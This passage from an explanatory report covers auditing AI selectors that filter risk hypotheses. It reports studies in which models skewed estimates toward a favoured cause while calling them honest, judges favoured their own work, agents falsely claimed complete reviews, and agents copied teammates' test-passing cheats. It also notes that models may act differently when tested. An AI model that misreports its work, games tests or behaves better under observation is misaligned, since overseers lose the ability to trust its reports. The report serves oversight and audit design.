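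A model can also favour an outcome unrelated to its developer. Betley and colleagues asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an answer on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and an answer on the other side would send it to a bad one. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave answers that favoured the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time, where an unbiased model would score 50%. Claude models often revised their figures until the answer favoured the good cause, while repeatedly writing in their reasoning that the estimate was honest. A selector that estimates the probability of a disaster while knowing what people will do with the answer is in a similar position, though these questions don't test how it would behave when lives are at stake.

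### Favouring its own or similar work

The model that selects hypotheses is often the same one that generated them, or a close relative. Many studies have found that AI judges prefer their own output. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found this bias in every model it tested. It also found that judges favoured a relative's output in nine of 12 pairings within the Qwen family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persists when judges follow a detailed marking scheme, and is stronger when a judge recognises the work as its own.

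Some of the earlier evidence that models favor their own answers was weaker than it looked. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, so it may pick its own wrong answer through confusion rather than self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four earlier studies with a control for this, which replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge preferred it. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own inferior answers 39% of the time, only 7 percentage points more often than it chose other models' inferior answers.

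The remaining bias could still hide faults. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that they tend to rate an action as less risky when the conversation presents it as their own. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) examined 318 test runs in which one of four judges scored its own behaviour. Whenever removing that judge changed the verdict, the verdict went from safe to misaligned.

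Hiding who produced a hypothesis is an easy but partial remedy. Betley and colleagues gave AI agents a file of answers, all written by one model but randomly labelled as the work of four different models. The agents favoured answers labelled as coming from more capable models and, in most tests, from their own developer. An instruction to assess the answers fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers, without the labels, removed it in both. Removing labels can't hide a familiar writing style, or the developer's name when the hypothesis is about the developer.

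### Claiming to have read everything

Selective reporting can also hide how much a selector examined. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI models on file reviews, such as a security audit of a billing service. Every file fitted within what the models could read at once. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the model's working record.

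By that lenient standard, models left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the final report claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Reviews falsely reported as complete missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for reviews that touched every file. Reviews whose reports disclosed the gap missed more, 77%, but their readers knew that more review was needed.

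Smyth and colleagues measured these rates on five demanding tasks, which they designed partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They suspect that training rewards the appearance of finished work, but didn't test this. Whatever the cause, if the selector for a risk queue reports that it considered all 10,000 hypotheses, the organisation should check the selector's log to see which ones it opened.

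### Whether people would select more fairly

People who select risks have conflicts of interest too. A safety officer's salary comes from the company whose product may be at fault, and an analyst may avoid a subject that annoys the director. Khullar and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people view their own past choices more favourably than the options they rejected. A biased AI selector could therefore still be fairer than the person it replaces. Finke and Casper, Betley and colleagues, and Smyth and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks, so their results can't show whether it would be.

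Investigators can repeat an AI selector's decisions, which is a clear advantage over a human selector. They can take hypotheses about its developer, substitute a rival's name and compare how often it selects each version. Reliably detecting a fall in the selection rate from 50% to 45% takes about 1,600 hypotheses in each version. A model can process these overnight without remembering the first version when it reads the second, whereas a person would soon notice what the test was about.

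This advantage depends on investigators having access to the version of the model that the organisation uses, with the same instructions, and to complete logs of what it read and discarded. If the owner refuses access or changes the model every week, a human selector may be easier to hold to account, since a person can testify, resign or talk to a journalist. The model's own explanation is a poor substitute for testing, as the giraffe estimates show. A model may also behave better during a test if it recognises that it is being tested.

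Biases in a widely used model are also harder to average out. If five people each have an independent 30% chance of missing a fault, all five will miss it about once in 400 cases. Five copies of a model with the same blind spot could all miss it 30% of the time.

Swapping company names in a hypothesis can test whether a ranking is fair only if the claim could be true of either company, so it doesn't work for hypotheses about a flaw peculiar to one model. An organisation can instead have models from several developers rank the same hypotheses, then have people review the ones they rank most differently. Agreement between the models is only limited evidence of fairness, because they may have learned the same mistakes from similar data.

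## Checking what was left out

Suppose reviewers examine the 50 top-ranked hypotheses out of 10,000 and confirm ten. They cannot infer from this how many of the other 9,950 are real without making assumptions about them. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this by noting that whatever reviewers find among the selected items, they would have found the same if every discarded item had been real. This is an extreme case of the selective labels problem, and the way around it is to examine some of the discarded hypotheses.

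### Random samples of the discard pile

In a US lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents it holds, and software often decides which ones people read. Lawyers routinely check the software with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents it rejected. According to a ruling summarised by the law firm Sidley, the sample typically contains 1,000 to 2,400 documents.

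If a share *q* of the discard pile is real, the chance that a random sample of *n* items contains no real ones is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a sample of 300 contains no real hypotheses, the bound is about 1%, which still allows about 100 real hypotheses among the 9,950 left out. In the running example, only 20 of the 10,000 are real. Even if the selector had missed all 20, a sample of 300 would contain none of them 54% of the time.

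Ruling out smaller numbers of misses takes much larger samples:

| To rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean checks needed in a pile of 9,950 |
|---|---|
| 100 or more missed | about 290 |
| 20 or more missed | about 1,380 |
| 10 or more missed | about 2,580 |
| Even one missed | about 9,450 |

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no plan that reliably clears a clean pile can cut these numbers by much more than two-thirds, even if it chooses each item based on the previous ones. Reviewers have to read nearly everything to rule out a single miss. The proof allows the missed items to be anywhere in the pile. A team that believes missed items tend to rank just below the cut-off can learn more from fewer checks, but only if it is right.

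The team also has to choose its selector before looking at the sample. If it finds misses and retrains the selector on them, it needs a fresh sample to test the new version.

### Why a low miss rate can hide poor recall

An elusion test measures the share of discarded items that are real. A low share does not guarantee high recall, though people often assume it does. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives an example in which 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant. Software rejects 491,500, and lawyers find ten relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 rejects. That is only 0.67% of the sample, but it implies about 3,300 missed documents and a recall of 67%. Because the estimate rests on ten finds, recall could be anywhere from 41% to 83%. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, so they had little reason to exaggerate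 the difficulty.

Real tests leave similar doubt. In a 2023 case on FindLaw, a company sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in a discard pile and found two relevant ones. At that rate, the whole pile would contain about 490 relevant documents, but the true number could plausibly be as low as 60 or as high as 1,800.

### What people wrongly dismissed

Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a more serious weakness. The law firm Redgrave found it in June 2026 when it compared two reviews of 45,004 documents from an opioid company's archive. In one review, software ranked the documents, 24 people read the highest-ranked ones, and the software learned from their verdicts. A sample of the documents the software discarded contained nothing relevant, so the software reported 100% recall. A specialist then read a random sample of all the documents, and by that measure recall was 64%.

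Reviewers had read many of the missing documents and wrongly rejected them, and the software had trained on those mistakes. The discard pile contained only documents that nobody had read, so sampling it could not reveal the reviewers' errors. The specialist's sample included only 73 relevant documents, so the 64% could be wrong by about ten points, far too little to explain the gap. Relativity's manual for the software, *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, warns that its validation does not check for human error.

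ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by an executive who advises plaintiffs on such disputes, cites a 2024 comparison in which sampling only the discard pile overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. Courts have begun to reject the practice. In lawsuits against Uber and over insulin prices, judges ordered samples of the documents that people had accepted, those they had rejected, and those nobody had read. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) covers the insulin ruling.

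A check on a risk queue should include hypotheses that reviewers dismissed. The checker should not know which ones these are, because someone who knows that colleagues rejected a claim may be inclined to agree.

The specialist in Redgrave's study was fallible too. After reading an AI's reasoning, he changed his verdict on ten documents from irrelevant to relevant, which suggests that he had missed at least 12% of the relevant ones. Cameron objects that nobody tested whether the AI's reasoning was correct or merely persuasive. It is harder to tell whether an AI has corrected or misled a specialist about a crisis scenario, because there may be no document to check.

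### Deciding when to stop reading

A team with a flexible budget could read down the ranking until real hypotheses stop appearing. Researchers often read ranked abstracts this way for systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. In *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026) tested 15 stopping rules on 81 collections that people had already screened in full.

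Stopping after a long run of irrelevant abstracts turned up only about a third of the relevant ones on average. Rankings often have a stretch of irrelevant items before a new cluster of relevant ones. A selector that has learned to recognise software flaws might rank all of those first, then hundreds of false claims, and only then the first real supplier failure.

Only one rule never stopped too early. It calculates how likely the recent results would be if the team had not yet reached its recall target, and stops when that becomes sufficiently unlikely. With a 95% target, however, the team read on average another 34% of the abstracts that remained when it could have stopped. One of the rule's inventors also co-wrote the study that tested it, but the other rules' failures are large enough that this probably matters little. On average 5% of the abstracts were relevant, and Repke and colleagues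 excluded collections with very few relevant ones, so the rule is untested at a base rate of 0.2%.

Many published reviews do not give readers enough information to judge this risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 that let software exclude studies without a human reading them. In 57 of these, the authors did not state when they stopped, and only seven discussed the bias this might cause.

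Two recent papers replace the recall target with stopping rules based on usefulness. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping when reviewers can answer their question with enough confidence, which saved work compared with existing rules in reviews of the accuracy of medical tests. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) proposes judging further reading by its expected benefit to the decision. These approaches suit a board deciding whether to delay a product, because one confirmed serious fault may be enough to decide. They are less suitable for a team repairing flaws, which needs to find every serious one.

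### Estimating the total from two selectors

Two selectors that search the same hypotheses separately can provide an estimate of how many real cases both missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 30 real cases from the first selector's list and 20 from the second's, and 15 cases are on both lists. The second selector found half of the first one's 30, so it seems to catch about half of all real cases. Since it found 20, the total should be about 40:

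estimated total = 30 × 20 / 15 = 40

The two lists contain 35 different cases, which leaves about five that neither selector found. Allowing only for chance, the true total could be anywhere from 35 to about 46.

The calculation assumes that the second selector is no more likely to find a case the first selector found than any other case. Suppose there are 80 real cases, but neither selector can recognise 40 of them. The counts could still be 30, 20 and 15, so the organisation would believe it had missed five cases when it had missed 45.

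Even a partial blind spot can make the estimate too low if both selectors share it. If 20 cases are obvious and each selector finds 90% of them, while 60 are obscure and each finds 10%, both selectors will find about 24 cases and share about 17. The estimated total is then 34, less than half the true total of 80, although neither selector influenced the other. If the selectors specialise in different subjects, their overlap is small and the estimate is too high.

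A low estimate is therefore only weak evidence that few cases were missed, but the second selector may still be worth running because it can find some of them. In the first example, a copy of the first selector would have caught none of the ten missed cases, but the second selector caught five, which cut the share missed from 25% to 12.5%.

### Keeping selectors apart

The estimate gets worse if one selector can see the other's work. Suppose the second selector copies ten of the first one's cases onto its own list. Its list grows to 30 cases and the overlap to 25, so the estimate falls from 40 to 36. The organisation now thinks it has missed one case instead of five, although neither selector has found anything new. If the second selector instead drops the five cases that the first had rejected, the estimate falls to 30, and nothing appears to be missing.

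*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives a reason to expect copying. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. He instructed the agents to report such a problem and forbade them to write code just to pass the test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated in this way, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

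An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw six neighbours' work without labels showing what had passed. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These experiments covered only programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. Agents may also have copied because the record contained working code, which differs from adopting another selector's judgement. Still, a selector that can read another's log could pick up a shortcut in the same way, such as dismissing any claim after a single search finds nothing, and both selectors would then miss the same cases.

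Running selectors in separate sessions should help. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. An organisation can therefore start each selector in a new session, give it only the original hypotheses, and compare the lists after both have finished. This prevents the selectors from copying each other, but they may still miss the same hypotheses because they share blind spots.

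### Planted cases

Airport scanners can insert an image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and record whether the screener reports it. An organisation can similarly add hypotheses with known answers to the generator's output. If it plants 40 real dangers, the selector passes 30, and reviewers confirm 24, then the selector's recall on the planted cases is 75%, the reviewers' recall on the cases they receive is 80%, and the whole process catches 60%. Improving only the selector would still leave a fifth of the passed cases unrecognised.

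Testing the selector this way takes almost no reviewing time, because software can record where each planted case ranks and remove it before reviewers see the list. An organisation could plant 1,000 cases and show reviewers only one a week. Before anyone acts on a planted case that reviewers have seen, the organisation has to reveal that it was a test, so that it doesn't lead to a factory being shut down, for example.

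Finding suitable cases is harder. Repke and colleagues tested a stopping rule that hides known relevant abstracts among the rest and counts how many have turned up. The rule needed 15 known abstracts to check for a recall of 80%, and collecting them would mean reading about 300 abstracts at random. If only 0.2% of hypotheses are real, collecting 15 real ones would mean reading about 7,500, so most organisations would have to adapt past incidents or insert faults into a test copy of their software.

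Planted cases will usually resemble dangers that someone has already thought of. Testing Canale's security system only on familiar attacks, for example, would have hidden how many unfamiliar ones it missed. It is better to have people who have never seen the selector's rules write the cases, and to replace the cases regularly. An AI selector may also recognise a planted case as a test and treat it with unusual care, so the cases should match real hypotheses in length, style and detail.

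### Appeals, logs and lotteries

People outside the organisation may know about a danger that its own checks would miss. An appeal lets them ask for a second review, but only if they know that a selector dismissed the hypothesis. Public criteria, such as those of the US vulnerability database, help because they let people see which hypotheses a selector is likely to dismiss.

No outside person submits an AI-generated hypothesis, so there is no sender to notice when it is dismissed. An organisation can instead send each department a list of one-line titles of the discarded hypotheses about its work. A purchasing manager could skim 100 titles in a few minutes and recognise the one about a supplier that has stopped answering emails. But the number of successful appeals doesn't measure how often the selector is wrong, because people appeal only against dismissals they notice and care about.

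A log of dismissals should record what the selector searched, what evidence it relied on, which version of the model was used, and what would reopen the case. If a shipping route closes, software can then find every dismissal that assumed it would stay open. After an accident, investigators can establish whether the generator never proposed the danger, the selector discarded it, or a reviewer rejected it, each of which needs a different fix. The log may also describe thousands of unrepaired weaknesses, which would be useful to attackers, so the organisation has to restrict who can read it.

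Filling some review places by lottery gives every hypothesis a chance of being checked, and it also provides verdicts on a random sample of the discarded hypotheses. The chances don't have to be equal. An organisation might give claims about mass casualties a one-in-50 chance and all other claims one in 5,000. To estimate the total it missed, it would count each real mass-casualty claim it found as 50 and each other real claim as 5,000. A single find in the second group would add 5,000 to the estimate, so an estimate based on one or two such finds is very unstable.

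### Dividing a budget of 50 reviews

Suppose the generator produces 10,000 new hypotheses each week, 20 of them real, and people can review 50. The ranking puts seven real ones in the first 25 places, two in the next 15 and one in the last ten. The organisation can give some of the 50 reviews to random checks of everything outside the ranked places:

| Ranked places | Random checks | Real dangers in the ranked places | Share of discards that could be real after a clean week | After a clean year | Chance of noticing a 1% failure within four weeks |
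|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 45 | 5 | 9.5 | 45% | 1.1% | 18% |
| 40 | 10 | 9 | 26% | 0.6% | 33% |
| 25 | 25 | 7 | 11% | 0.2% | 63% |

In a 1% failure, one in 100 discarded hypotheses is real, which is about 100 a week. This might happen if a war made many supplier warnings come true. The yearly figures assume that the selector stays the same. If its developer updates the model every month, the organisation has to restart the count after each update.

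Random checks can warn of a large failure, but they are a poor way to find individual dangers. The ten weekly checks find about one real danger every two years, and giving up ten ranked places to make room for them means missing about 52 a year.

The organisation can learn more by aiming most of its checks at near misses, the hypotheses that passed the filter but ranked too low for anyone to read. In the running example, the filter passes 518 hypotheses, 19 of them real. If reviewers read the top 40 and find nine, the other ten are among 478 near misses, where about one in 48 is real. One reasonable split is:

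| Reviews a week | What reviewers read | What a year of these reviews can show |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Top of the ranking | Nine real dangers a week |
| 6 | Random near misses | Roughly how many real near misses there are, to within a factor of two or so |
| 2 | Random hypotheses that the filter stopped | Only a large failure, since a clean year still allows about 270 real ones a week |
| 1 | A planted case | The reviewers' success rate on such cases, to within about 11 percentage points |
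| 1 | An appeal | Whether a danger that someone already suspects is real |

An organisation with a new selector should do more checks until it knows how well the selector performs. An organisation can do fewer checks if its mistaken dismissals usually come to light quickly and do little harm.

### When one missed hypothesis would be catastrophic

The main objection to sampling is that an organisation may care most about a single hypothesis. Under the split above, if the filter rejects a hypothesis about a catastrophe, that hypothesis has about a 1% chance of reaching a reviewer in a year, even if the generator produces it again every week. Finding nothing serious in the sample would therefore be almost no evidence that the filter had not rejected it. The objection is correct, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's result means that a better sampling plan cannot overcome it.

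An AI model can also reread the whole discard pile, looking only for claims of catastrophe, and send the few with the best evidence to human reviewers. This model should come from a different developer than the one that did the first sorting, and it should not see the first model's verdicts. In Redgrave's study, an AI review found 88% of the relevant documents and took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, while the conventional review found 64% and took 1,123 hours. However, the AI also flagged more irrelevant documents, and it was following a detailed legal test that has no equivalent for unprecedented disasters.

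Planting claims about catastrophic risks among the selector's inputs can show whether it tends to discard them. If the selector discards three out of 20, the organisation knows it has a serious problem without waiting for a real disaster. If the selector passes all 20, it could still be discarding up to 14% of similar claims (the one-sided 95% confidence limit), and it may discard dissimilar claims much more often.

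An organisation can also depend less on choosing the right hypothesis. A hospital with reliable backup power can keep working through a power cut, whether the cause is a storm, a cyberattack or something nobody listed. A manufacturer with three months' supply of chips can survive a one-month halt in chip production without having predicted the blockade or earthquake that caused it. Such precautions cost money every year, and the manufacturer would still run out of chips if the halt lasted six months.
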